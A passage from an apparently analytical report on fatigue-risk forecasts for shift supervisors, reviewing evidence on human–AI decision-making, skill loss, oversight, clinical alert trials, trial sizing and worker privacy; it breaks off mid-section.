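*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It compared performance using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. People with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

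The result depended heavily on who was stronger to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design and an AI with the same accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
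| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analyse such results by counting corrections. If people keep every answer on which they and the system agree, then:

Accuracy together − system's accuracy = system's errors corrected − system's right answers rejected

When people checked the system's answers, they rejected four more right answers than they corrected wrong ones for every 100 hotel reviews, but corrected 17 more than they spoiled for every 100 birds. Whether the system helps the person can be measured the same way, by subtracting the number of the person's right answers that the system spoils from the number of wrong ones it corrects.

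Across seven clinical cases, Campagner and colleagues found a "dominance trap", in which a system that was much more accurate than people discouraged them from correcting it. They also found that, despite automation bias, a person and a system together could still outperform either alone if they tended to make different errors. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* gives the same explanation for the results of a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which mixed groups of doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of either kind because their errors partly cancelled out.

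Later results have not removed the gap. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2022 and 2023 experiments in the 2024 analysis showed no overall gain or loss against the better of people alone and AI alone, a possible sign that the problem was fading. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated the comparison with 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 results that also included AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35). Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the task.

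AI agents searched for papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. They also excluded simple predictive models, which include most error-risk forecasts.

Medical trials have had similarly mixed results. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading, and had 44% less reading to do. But Sánchez reports that on written diagnostic cases, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%.

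Nobody yet knows which pattern a fatigue forecast would follow. The rail scores in section 2 identified accidents barely better than chance, so an experienced supervisor could well be more accurate than the forecast. But the forecasting studies in sections 2 and 3 did not measure how well supervisors predict errors on their own.

Requiring supervisors with a forecast to outperform both the forecast alone and supervisors alone is a stricter test than most sites need. A forecast can't call in a relief signaller, so a site has to choose between supervisors with a forecast and supervisors without one. The general evidence favours giving supervisors a forecast, as long as they keep contributing something of their own.

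### What happens to skill

The most direct measurement of skill loss comes from colonoscopy. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. Sánchez treats this drop as a signal from a single before-and-after study, since other changes over the same period could have contributed. The American College of Gastroenterology (2025) mentions a possible mechanism. In another study, people's eyes travelled a shorter distance across colonoscopy videos when detection software was running, but the study didn't test whether this continued once the software was off.

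*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people, which give stronger evidence of cause but on different tasks, such as mathematics and reading. AI help improved people's results while it was available. Once it was gone, they did worse and gave up more often. This may reflect a loss of persistence as much as a loss of skill.

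*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes between losing a skill, never developing it, and learning a distorted version of it. All three could happen in a control room. An experienced supervisor may stop noticing slow speech on the radio, a new one may never learn to notice it, and either may come to believe that only people working many night shifts in a row get tired, because those are the people the forecast flags.

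It is hard to know how far the medical results apply to judging fitness for work. A doctor can learn from biopsies and later scans, but a supervisor gets little such feedback (section 6). Supervisors may therefore have less skill to lose, but fewer chances to rebuild it. Workers' judgement of themselves could suffer too. Someone who feels exhausted but has a good score might decide not to speak up.

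A site could check with little effort whether supervisors get worse at judging alertness once they rely on the forecast. Before the site installs it, supervisors would rate each person's alertness at the start of some shifts, and the crew would then take a short reaction-time test. Repeating this every few months after installation, with the forecast hidden, would show whether the ratings still matched the test results as well as before.

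Skill also matters after a slip has begun. The opinion article *The Hidden Safety Risk of AI* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026) argues that companies that invest in prediction may weaken people's ability to stop a mistake from becoming fatal. The concern applies to any forecast with 70% sensitivity, because the crew has to handle the other 30% of errors without warning.

### The dispute over human oversight

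Employers and regulators often rely on a person who can overrule the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defends such oversight, provided that organisations design it deliberately. The simplest task is to take over when the system fails. It is harder to detect and correct wrong outputs, and hardest to do so while leaving the right ones alone.

Supporters can point to Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screened reports of child abuse and neglect overrode many of the mistaken scores from a risk tool. The staff had the caller's account as well as the score.

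Ben Green of the University of Michigan discusses that case but reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that people generally override algorithms badly, and that requiring oversight lets organisations adopt flawed systems while shifting the blame to front-line staff. In an earlier experiment by Green and Chen, described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), participants made pretrial decisions with or without a risk score. The score didn't make them more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

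Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify the algorithm, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit the justification and evidence to public review.

His point about blame also applies to staffing forecasts. A supervisor who receives a red warning at 22:00 and has no relief staff can't do much about it, but the log will show that they were warned. Gaube and colleagues call this an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. Section 9 covers the legal side.

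The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The Allegheny case shows that people can catch a system's errors, while Green objects that a rule requiring a person to be present doesn't ensure that they will. Neither side has much evidence from ordinary work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight is conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks.

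Even so, the cases in which people did catch errors have some conditions in common:

| Condition | Evidence | In a control room |
|---|---|---|
| The person is good at the task unaided | Bird images: 90% together, 81% for people alone | Supervisors who can recognise fatigue |
| The person has other information | Allegheny staff had the caller's account | A conversation with each signaller |
| The person and system make different errors | Campagner and colleagues' clinical cases | Judgements that don't just repeat the roster |
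| The person has time to check | Longer viewing times made people trust their own judgement more | A protected period before the shift |
| The person expects errors | Kupfer's participants checked more after hearing about possible errors | Known misses in the briefing |

The power to act also matters, although the support for this is mainly theoretical. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that overriding the system should not harm the overseer's career. That condition isn't met when a supervisor's bonus depends on low overtime, because arranging relief that the forecast didn't recommend puts the bonus at risk.

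### Judging before seeing the forecast

Asking people to make their own judgement first is one of the ways to reduce over-reliance with the best experimental support. Agudo and colleagues had participants assess a defendant's guilt, and those who saw the AI's assessment before forming a view were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of making 199 people think before accepting AI advice on food ingredients, including having them decide alone first. These methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the advice did, but participants liked them less.

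Making a judgment before seeing the AI's answer also has drawbacks. In a study of 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists, doctors were more accurate overall when they saw the AI's answer first, although wrong answers misled them more. Some who judged first clung to their initial opinion, and others trusted the AI too much after its answer matched theirs.

A supervisor could make the first judgement in two minutes by writing down which signallers worry them, and why, before opening the forecast. If the forecast then flags someone else, the supervisor has two people to ask about and should not dismiss either because they appear on only one list.

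### Showing what the forecast leaves out

Kupfer's result suggests telling supervisors plainly that the forecast can be wrong. Nourani and colleagues found that people who saw a system's weaknesses first made fewer errors than those who saw its strengths first, but underestimated what it could do. An introduction to a forecast should therefore include both its successes and its misses.

Supervisors would soon stop noticing a permanent warning that the forecast "may not reflect all factors", but they could act on a note about a particular gap in the data, such as "No sleep data for position 2 since Tuesday. Ask before 23:00."

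The display could also show the risk that remains when there is no warning. With the stricter threshold in section 4, four errors occurred in 9,794 hours without a warning, or about 1 in 2,400 hours, compared with 1 in 1,000 overall. That rate alone makes the absence of a warning look reassuring, so supervisors should also see that 4 in 10 errors came without one, which is a better reason to keep checking.

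Grading the unwarned hours by risk might help further, if the model can rank them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested AI advisers that were each right 66% of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, measured as an AUC. Each 0.1 increase in AUC went with a gain of about two percentage points over the better of the person and the AI. However, the 2024 meta-analysis found that showing confidence made no significant difference on average. Confidence may help only when it is informative, and grades from a model that ranks hours little better than chance would mostly be noise.

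### Explanations

People can take a system's explanations as a further reason to trust it, though designers often hope explanations will expose its mistakes. In a study of 92 radiologists, heatmaps marking the AI's findings improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong. In maze-solving experiments with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only under certain conditions, such as when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to use.

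The two meta-analyses also differ on explanations. In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference, while in the 2026 analysis they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The 2026 comparison was exploratory and can't show that the explanations caused the larger gains.

An explanation is most useful when the supervisor can check it. For example, the supervisor can easily confirm "four hours' sleep" with the signaller. But explanations can't make up for missing warnings. Rodrigues and Creen break each air traffic forecast down into the contributions of its inputs. For an hour with no warning, the breakdown would show that all the known inputs looked normal. It could not include the sick child, because nobody had entered that into the system.

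### Drills with planted misses

The most direct way to address errors of omission is to have people practice on cases that the system got wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends including such cases in training, but this proposal is untested, and the doctors who were misled despite their AI training are a reason for caution. In the alarm experiments in section 6, practice with feedback helped participants estimate how often a system missed things, which is a narrower skill than finding the misses.

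A drill for supervisors could use a past shift, with the names removed, in which a signaller made an error that the system hadn't warned about. The supervisor would see the original display, then decide whom to question and what to ask. A colleague playing the signaller would mention being up with a sick child only if asked about sleep. Some drills should contain no hidden problem, so that supervisors don't learn to assume that something is wrong whenever the system gives no warning.

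Trainers should not hide real warnings during live work to see whether anyone notices, because that would remove protection on nights when the forecast has found a risk. They can measure progress in drills instead, by counting how many planted misses each supervisor finds and how many fit signallers each one relieves unnecessarily.

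## How to test whether warnings prevent errors, and what trials found

When a protective action prevents an error, the correct warning looks false (section 1), which distorts the record of any system in use. Suppose a system warns about 100 night shifts, 10 of which would have included an error if nobody had acted. The supervisor arranges relief every time, which prevents 5 of the 10 errors. The record then shows 5 errors after 100 warnings, so the positive predictive value appears to have halved from 10% to 5%, although the forecast is no less accurate.

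Measured sensitivity is also too low. If another 5 errors happened in shifts without a warning, the system identified 10 of the 15 dangerous shifts (67%), but the record shows it identifying only 5 of 10 (50%).

A site could undo the distortion if it knew how well the action works:

True positive predictive value = recorded value / (1 − a × e)

Here a is the share of warnings that the supervisor acts on and e is the share of errors that the action prevents. In the example, 5% / (1 − 1 × 0.5) = 10%. But the site can't calculate e from the record. It would also see five errors after 100 warnings if the model were worse, with only 5% of its warnings right, and relief prevented nothing. To tell these two cases apart, the site has to compare similar shifts with and without warnings.

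### What retraining does

Developers often retrain a model on recent records. If the site in the example does this, the model will estimate a 5% risk for such nights, because the records don't show that relief prevented the other errors. If the threshold is 8%, the warnings stop, and all 10 errors happen the following year. Retraining on both years gives 15 errors in 200 shifts, or 7.5%, so the system issues no warnings for another year. The forecast rises back above 8% only after that year, when the records show 25 errors in 300 shifts. Relief would have prevented 10 of the errors that happened in the two years without warnings.

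Developers can give the model the supervisor's action as an extra input, then use it to forecast each new shift as if nobody will act. This works only if supervisors sometimes don't act on similar shifts. If they relieve every signaller who has slept only three hours, the training data will have no examples of what happens when such a signaller stays on duty.

Hospitals can recover some of the lost information by reviewing cases. In *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards*, Pulick, Carey and colleagues report that doctors read the charts of 3,995 patients flagged by a risk score and judged that 2,480 of them had truly deteriorated. The researchers warn that without such a review, a model that recommends treatments can only learn to mimic what doctors already do. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a continuous version,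 in which intensive care doctors visit the 15 patients with the highest scores each day and the hospital group uses their assessments as the correct answers when it retrains the model.

Prevented staff errors are harder to review than cases where treatment saved a patient, because the patient's chart still shows abnormal blood pressure and test results. If a signaller who would have made a mistake at 03:30 goes home at 03:00, there is no record to show that the mistake would have happened.

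### Forecasts that fulfil themselves

Warnings can also make a forecast look better than it is. A supervisor who sees a red band for a signaller will probably watch them closely and notice slips that would otherwise go unrecorded. If supervisors record half of the errors on ordinary shifts and all of them on closely watched shifts, warned shifts will look twice as risky even if the system picks them at random.

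Sometimes the response to a warning causes the event it forecast, as when the controller in section 5 ordered a go-around because of a false go-around warning. Hospital studies often count an emergency transfer to intensive care as deterioration, so a false warning can count as correct if it prompts a cautious doctor to transfer the patient. Retraining on such cases then reinforces the error, because it trains the model to predict transfers for similar patients.

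### Running silently and recording actions

The simplest protection is to run the system first without showing anyone its forecasts. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* proposes this "shadow" deployment to measure accuracy, detect late data and adjust thresholds. Alerts would then go live in a few beds or units, with named recipients, an agreed response and rules for stopping.

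Supervisors still notice and help tired people during a silent period, so it measures the risk that remains after their usual precautions, which is the risk a new warning would have to reduce. A silent period has to be long when errors are rare. A control centre with four positions staffed around the clock has about 35,000 working hours a year, so at one error per 1,000 hours it would record 35 errors. If the system flagged 21 of them, its measured sensitivity would be 60%, with a margin of about 16 percentage points either way.

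Once warnings go live, the site needs to record what the recipient did after each one, even if they did nothing. The record helps explain a result, but comparing the warnings people acted on with those they ignored is a poor way to measure the benefit. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* made this comparison among 2,906 hospital patients who triggered an alert. Staff reassessed or treated 1,409 of them within 24 hours, and 1.06% of this group had a cardiac arrest on the ward. Among the rest, whom the researchers called the usual care group, 2.07% did. These percentages imply about 15 arrests in the first group and 31 in the second.

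The researchers adjusted for known differences between the groups, but staff chose whom to help, possibly for reasons the data don't show. Timing is also a problem. A patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone had responded, could be counted in the usual care group because of the arrest. Counting such patients there would make responding look protective even if it had no effect.

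### Comparing units

Randomisation removes bias in who gets help. For staffing forecasts, it is usually best to randomise whole control centres, wards or mines. A supervisor who received warnings about half of the crew would probably start to look at the other half differently, and relief sent to a warned position might come from an unwarned one. Researchers should also count every error in the unit, including those that occurred without a warning. Otherwise they could miss errors that the protective action moved elsewhere.

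Managers who want every site to have the system eventually can use a *stepped-wedge* trial. All sites begin without warnings and switch them on in a random order, perhaps two sites every three months. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets out this design for several Korean hospitals. The design's weakness is that the months with warnings come later on average, so analysts have to separate the system's effect from other changes over time.

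Two other designs don't use randomisation. One compares the change in units that adopt the system with the change over the same period in units that don't. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a Canadian study that used this design to evaluate a system called CHARTwatch, with 13,649 general medicine admissions and 8,470 admissions on comparison wards. Nurses used the risk forecasts to decide whom to monitor and which nurse should take which patient, which is similar to the staffing decisions a shift supervisor makes.

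The other design, *regression discontinuity*, compares cases just above the warning threshold with those just below it. Both groups have nearly the same risk, but only the first triggers a warning. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) used this design at a single hospital, where the Epic Deterioration Index, a risk score built into widely used medical records software, triggered the intervention. Among 9,938 patients, the study linked the intervention to a 10.4-percentage-point lower risk of an emergency team call, an intensive care transfer or a cardiac arrest. The result applies mainly to patients near the threshold. This design would rarely have enough data for operational errors. In section 4, the 800 hours between two thresholds contained only one error.

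### Watching for drift

A model can lose accuracy after launch, for example when a site adopts a new roster or a wristband starts recording sleep differently. A sudden rise or fall in the number of warnings can reveal a change in the data, but it doesn't show whether the forecasts are still right. Errors in hours when the forecast risk was just below the warning threshold are more informative, because nobody was acting on a warning then.

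The site could also withhold a few randomly chosen warnings from those closest to the break-even point. Relief in those hours costs about as much as it saves, so the site loses little on average and can measure how often errors occur when no one acts. Withholding these warnings is easier to defend than hiding real warnings as a drill, which Section 7 advised against, if staff have agreed in advance and every higher-risk warning still goes out. However, the site would need to do this for years to learn much about rare errors.

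### How many hours a trial needs

The looser threshold in section 4 catches 70% of errors and relief prevents 40% of those, so the system should reduce errors by 28%. A two-arm trial needs roughly this many hours in each arm:

Hours per arm = 7.85 × (r₀ + r₁) / (r₀ − r₁)²

Here r₀ is the error rate without warnings and r₁ is the rate with them. The constant 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. With one error per 1,000 hours, r₀ is 0.001 and r₁ is 0.00072:

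7.85 × 0.00172 / 0.00028² = about 172,000 hours

The researchers would expect about 172 errors in one arm and 124 in the other. Five centres with four positions each could supply enough hours for one arm in a year. Smaller effects need far larger trials:

| Scenario from section 4 | Fall in errors | Hours per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Looser threshold, relief after every warning | 28% | 172,000 |
| Stricter threshold, relief after every warning | 24% | 240,000 |
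| Looser threshold, relief after 60% of warnings | 17% | 510,000 |

The stricter threshold is better for the centre, but its benefit is harder to prove. Alert fatigue increases the required trial size even more. If supervisors ignore 40% of warnings, the trial must be three times as large.

These figures treat every hour as independent. If researchers randomise whole centres, they also have to allow for some centres being safer than others to begin with. The number of hours rises by this factor:

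1 + k² × y × (r₀² + r₁²) / (r₀ + r₁)

Here y is the number of hours per centre and k is the typical difference between centres' true error rates, as a share of the average. If k is 25% and each centre contributes 35,000 hours, the factor is about 2.9, and the trial needs roughly 500,000 hours per arm, or 15 centres per arm for a year. Running the trial for longer reduces the number of centres needed, but not below about 10 per arm. A stepped-wedge trial can need fewer centres because it also compares each centre with itself.

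Researchers could count near misses instead. If these are ten times as common as errors and fall by the same proportion, the trial needs a tenth of the hours. But near misses are often recorded only if someone reports them (section 9), and the warnings might change how willing people are to report them.

### The CONCERN trial

Hospitals provide the best evidence on the effects of warning staff hours ahead. Their systems forecast that a patient will deteriorate, not that staff will make a mistake, so the trials test whether staff act on a warning in time and whether it helps.

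The most encouraging result comes from CONCERN, a US system. Nurses tend to check more often on patients they are worried about, sometimes before vital signs change. CONCERN detects this from the timing and frequency of their records and gives each patient an hourly risk score. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, the system identified deterioration nearly two days earlier than traditional methods.

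The researchers randomised 74 hospital units in two health systems and followed 60,893 hospital stays over a year. According to Patient Safety Solutions, the care team was informed by the score in 33,024 stays and provided usual care in the other 27,869. In results published in April 2025, patients whose care teams were informed by the score had a 35.6% lower risk of death at any given time in hospital and a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis than patients who received usual care.

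NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in the units with the score, compared with 0.95% in the usual care units. That is about 180 deaths against 265, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. The unadjusted death rate was 42% lower with the score, a larger difference than the 35.6% in the main analysis. The two figures measure slightly different things, but patients in the usual care units may also have been somewhat sicker to start with.

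Patients in the units with the score were about 25% more likely to be transferred to intensive care, which suggests that staff took the warnings seriously and escalated care sooner. Transfers are the only change in care among the headline results, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from them and how much from closer observation, earlier treatment or a doctor's visit.

Veeva's registry entry, *CONCERN clinical decision support CDS system*, lists the trial as open label, meaning that staff knew which group they were in. This could affect sepsis diagnoses and transfers, which depend on clinicians' decisions, but it matters little for counting deaths. The entry also lists many kinds of unit as excluded, including emergency, cancer and children's wards. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, does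 not include sepsis among the outcomes in its stated aim, so I would give the sepsis result less weight than the result for deaths.

*AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives the original finding that hospital stays were 11.2% shorter, but a 2026 correction changed the reduction to 4% (95% confidence interval 1% to 7%).

The 35.6% reduction in deaths is surprisingly large. A warning system can prevent deaths only among the patients it flags, unless it also changes care for the others. If CONCERN had flagged 80% of the patients who would otherwise have died (an invented figure), their care teams would have had to save about 45% of them to achieve that reduction. That is possible for conditions such as sepsis, where early treatment matters, but a second trial at other hospitals would make the result much easier to believe.

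The score rises when nurses check a patient more often, and a nurse who sees a high score may well check more often. Such a feedback loop could distort the model's apparent accuracy and any later version trained on the same records, but it doesn't undermine the trial's comparison of deaths.

### Trials that found little or no benefit

*Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 randomised trials and found that the technologies had no clear effect on deaths or emergency transfers to intensive care. The table shows odds ratios, where a figure below 1 means fewer events than with standard care. Each range has a 95% probability of containing the true effect, given the researchers' model.

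| Type of system | Deaths | Emergency transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts based on fixed rules | 0.91 (0.35 to 2.30) | 1.20 (0.56 to 2.59) |
| Predictive models | 1.22 (0.61 to 2.31) | 0.95 (0.58 to 1.52) |
| Continuous monitoring of vital signs | 0.70 (0.36 to 1.29) | 0.70 (0.37 to 1.28) |

Each of these ranges includes both a large benefit and a serious harm, so they don't show that the systems are ineffective. Yin and colleagues rated their confidence in all of the comparisons as very low. The analysis of deaths used six trials with 13,716 observations, less than a quarter of the CONCERN total. It excluded CONCERN because that trial combined ordinary wards with intensive care and had no separate result for the wards.

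The row for predictive models is based on two trials. The older one, *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (Kollef, Chen and colleagues, 2014), studied 571 patients at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis. The system sent alerts to an emergency response team for one group of patients and hid them for the other. Of the patients whose alerts were sent, 17.8% went to intensive care, compared with 18.2% of those whose alerts were hidden.

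*A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) tested a display called CoMET on an 85-bed heart ward. The trial randomised groups of beds and covered 10,422 hospital visits. The display showed how each patient's risk was changing, but staff didn't have to respond in a set way. Patients with a large spike in their risk score stayed in hospital twice as long as the others (6.8 days compared with 3.4), so the score was informative. However, the display made no difference to the main outcome, which combined deaths with emergencies such as cardiac arrest.

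Clinicians weakened the test by moving 11% of patients into or out of the beds with displays. The researchers had to drop those patients from the analysis from the time they moved. Yin and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of bias because the patients moved to beds with displays tended to seem sicker. A trial in a control centre could have the same problem, because supervisors who believe in the forecast may move the people they worry about to the positions that have it.

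In one well-known failure, the forecasts themselves were poor. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model at the University of Michigan. It had an AUC of 0.63 and missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, while giving alerts in 18% of hospital stays. Epic has since released a second version that hospitals can train on their own records, but the earlier results still show why a hospital should first run a purchased model on its own patients without showing staff the alerts.

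### Larger benefits in weaker designs

Epic's other model, the Deterioration Index, looks better in a recent study, though the study was not randomised. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes the model's introduction at 11 New Jersey hospitals, where the highest scores automatically alerted an emergency response team. Among 23,132 high-risk patients, the death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the model was introduced, and the odds of death were 18% lower after adjusting for risk.

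The share of high-risk stays with a response team visit also rose, from 25.3% to 37.5%. Per 100 high-risk stays, 12.2 more included a visit and there were 4.5 fewer deaths. If the extra visits explained the whole drop in deaths, more than one in three of them would have saved a life, which is hard to believe. Some of the benefit could have come from earlier visits to patients the team would have seen anyway, from the staff training that came with the system, or from other improvements in care over the same period. The researchers credit a combination of training, awareness and alerts.

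A study at Kaiser Permanente in California had a better comparison group: hospitals that had not yet switched the system on. HealthDay reports that the study covered 43,949 hospital stays in which a patient reached the alert threshold. The risk of death within 30 days of the alert was 16% lower where the system was running, but the hospitals may have differed in other ways.

One plausible but unproven explanation is that warnings work when they go straight to a team with a duty to respond, and fail when they only appear on a screen. The New Jersey and CoMET results fit this explanation, but the St Louis alerts also went to a response team and made almost no difference to transfers. Yin and colleagues did not directly compare ways of fitting warnings into staff's work, and they warn against concluding that this matters more than the type of model. A trial could test the explanation by giving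 every unit the same forecast and randomising only the response procedure.

### Field evidence for error-risk forecasts

Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial in rail, aviation or mining that counted operational errors with and without warnings given hours ahead. The rail and flight attendant studies in section 2 tested whether scores matched accidents or reaction times. SafeOPS gave controllers warnings, but only in simulations and only seconds or minutes ahead. Landrigan and colleagues showed with junior doctors' shifts that a trial can count staff errors (section 5), but their trial tested a change to everyone's roster and involved no forecast.

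Nursing has come closest to a field test. *An AI-Enabled Predictive Harm Response Management Algorithmic Tool to Reduce Adverse Events* (2026) describes PreHaRM, an Australian project that forecasts medication errors, falls and violence at hospitals in Adelaide. Of these, only medication errors are clearly staff errors. The developers combined rosters, staff details, patient records and incident reports into about 1.79 million shift-level records with 844 possible inputs. They trained the models on earlier periods and tested them on later ones, which helps prevent information from the test data from leaking into training.

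The hospitals have scheduled a silent trial for 2026 to 2027, subject to approval. It should be a demanding test, because the training data end in June 2022 and include the pandemic. The developers calculated some inputs both at the start of the shift and at the time of an incident. If the final model uses the incident-time values, that would be a form of information leakage (section 3), and running the model live would expose it.

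Vendors report more impressive numbers. Fatigue Science's *Predictive Fatigue Risk Management Software for Mining & Heavy Industry* reports that fatigue events detected by in-cab cameras fell by 37% in a year at one large mine, and by a further 31% in the next period, which would be a combined fall of about 57%. The company says the result was audited, but an audit can confirm the counts without showing what caused the fall, and the company describes no comparison group.

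Many other things could reduce camera events. The mine may have bought the system after an unusually bad year, in which case some improvement was likely anyway. Drivers may have become used to the cameras, managers may have changed the roster, or the camera supplier may have updated its software. If trucks ran fewer hours, there would be fewer events even at the same rate. Camera events are also not operational errors.

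I think the 37% fall justifies running a trial but is weak evidence that other sites would get the same result. Mines are unusually well suited to a trial because their cameras count events automatically, and these events are much more common than accidents. If the cameras recorded one event per 100 driving hours (an invented rate), detecting a 37% fall would take about 9,300 hours per arm, before allowing for differences between crews. The three mines in section 2's microsleep comparison logged 2.1 million hours.

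A mining company could give every crew the same cameras and sleep tracking, then switch on the supervisors' warnings crew by crew in a random order. Staff who didn't know which crews had warnings would review the camera footage and count events per 1,000 hours driven. The company would also record relief, delays, vehicle damage and near misses to see whether fewer camera events led to fewer errors.

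## Worker monitoring, blame and the law

The mining trial suggested in section 8 would need drivers who wear a wristband at home and don't cover the camera in the cab. Everyday forecasts depend on the same cooperation, because the employer has the roster but only workers can report their sleep honestly, and often only they know about a near miss. Lee (2022), in *Exploring Fatigue Management of Haul Truck Drivers Through a Socio-Technical Perspective*, notes that mines monitor drivers' fatigue during productive driving but know very little about their personal time, which directly affects their fitness for work.

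A worker who distrusts the system can look safer than they are by leaving the wristband off, reporting seven hours of sleep instead of four, or keeping quiet about a slip that nobody else saw.

### How discipline hides fatigue

Lee describes focus groups that Filtness and Naweed held with Australian train drivers. The drivers treated "fatigue" as a taboo word and were afraid to report an episode to managers. They most feared the mandatory medical assessment, which they saw as a threat to their jobs. They wouldn't give a sleep disorder as the reason for their fatigue, but they were willing to tell the investigator they had dozed off.

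An employer may see a medical assessment as care rather than discipline, but if drivers could lose their jobs over the result, it discourages reporting just as much as discipline would.

Hidden fatigue can also mislead a model that learns from error reports. Suppose, with invented figures, that workers report most of the errors they make when rested but few of those they make when tired:

| | Hours worked | Actual errors | Share reported | Errors on record | Recorded error rate |
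|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tired | 1,000 | 10 | 20% | 2 | 0.2% |
| Rested | 4,000 | 10 | 80% | 8 | 0.2% |

Tired workers make errors four times as often as rested workers, but a model trained on this record would predict the same error rate for both. Managers could also be misled. If workers reported all 20 errors before a disciplinary crackdown, and now make just as many but report only 10, discipline would appear to have halved the error rate.

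### Whether workers accept monitoring

Lee surveyed haul-truck drivers at four mines about fatigue and the technology that monitors it. The survey was anonymous and followed closed-door focus groups, so that drivers could speak without fear of punishment. An initial analysis linked the drivers' answers to their mine, their experience in the job and their overall driving experience. Drivers at one mine may therefore not welcome a system that drivers at another accepted.

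The controllers in section 5's go-around study cared most about reliability, but they were judging predictions about aircraft. They might have had other objections to a tool that predicted their own mistakes.

Workers' behavior can reveal more than a survey. A site could track how many nights people wear the wristband and compare the near misses they report with the events that cameras or radar record automatically. If reports fall while the automatic count stays the same, workers are probably hiding more near misses.

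### What the forecast reveals about a worker

A forecast can protect people without showing the supervisor everyone's sleep. The main designs differ in who learns what:

| Design | Gain in safety | Cost in privacy or fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Score for a named person, shown to the supervisor | The supervisor can relieve the right person | The score reveals something about home life and could affect pay or promotion |
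| Score for a position or hour | The supervisor can move a task or add a checker | The score misses someone who slept badly on an otherwise ordinary night |
| Private score, shown only to the worker | The worker can nap, use caffeine or ask for relief, and has less reason to falsify data | The worker has to speak up, and may not be able to leave the position |

A risk score for a position isn't anonymous if it uses sleep data, because everyone on shift knows who is working there. To protect privacy, the score has to rely on data such as the time of day, the traffic and the planned work. This may not reduce accuracy much, because the strongest predictor in the FAA's models in section 3 is crossing flight paths, which contain no information about the controller.

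Risk scores linked to named workers can also be unfair to people who cope well with little sleep, unless the model has adapted to them. Parents of young children and people with sleep disorders may get more warnings than their colleagues, even if they have never made an error.

Most sites could reasonably start by showing supervisors a score for each position and showing each worker their own score privately. Workers would have the right to ask for relief without explaining why. The site could then test whether showing supervisors named scores prevents enough additional errors to justify the loss of privacy.

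### When a high score costs a worker pay

In *Explainable Machine Learning for Concurrent Screening of Elevated Work-Related Fatigue*, Wang and Chen (2026) studied 314 employees of an electronics manufacturer in Taiwan. Their model estimates who is currently fatigued, rather than who will be, from overtime records, health examinations and workers' own accounts of their sleep, exercise, smoking and drinking. It sorts workers into low, moderate and high priority for a review of their overtime.

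Wang and Chen rule out using the model for personnel evaluation or punishment, and they recognise that workers may value overtime for the money. Their results show what could happen if an employer ignored that advice and simply stopped overtime for everyone above a certain tier. The counts below follow from their percentages:

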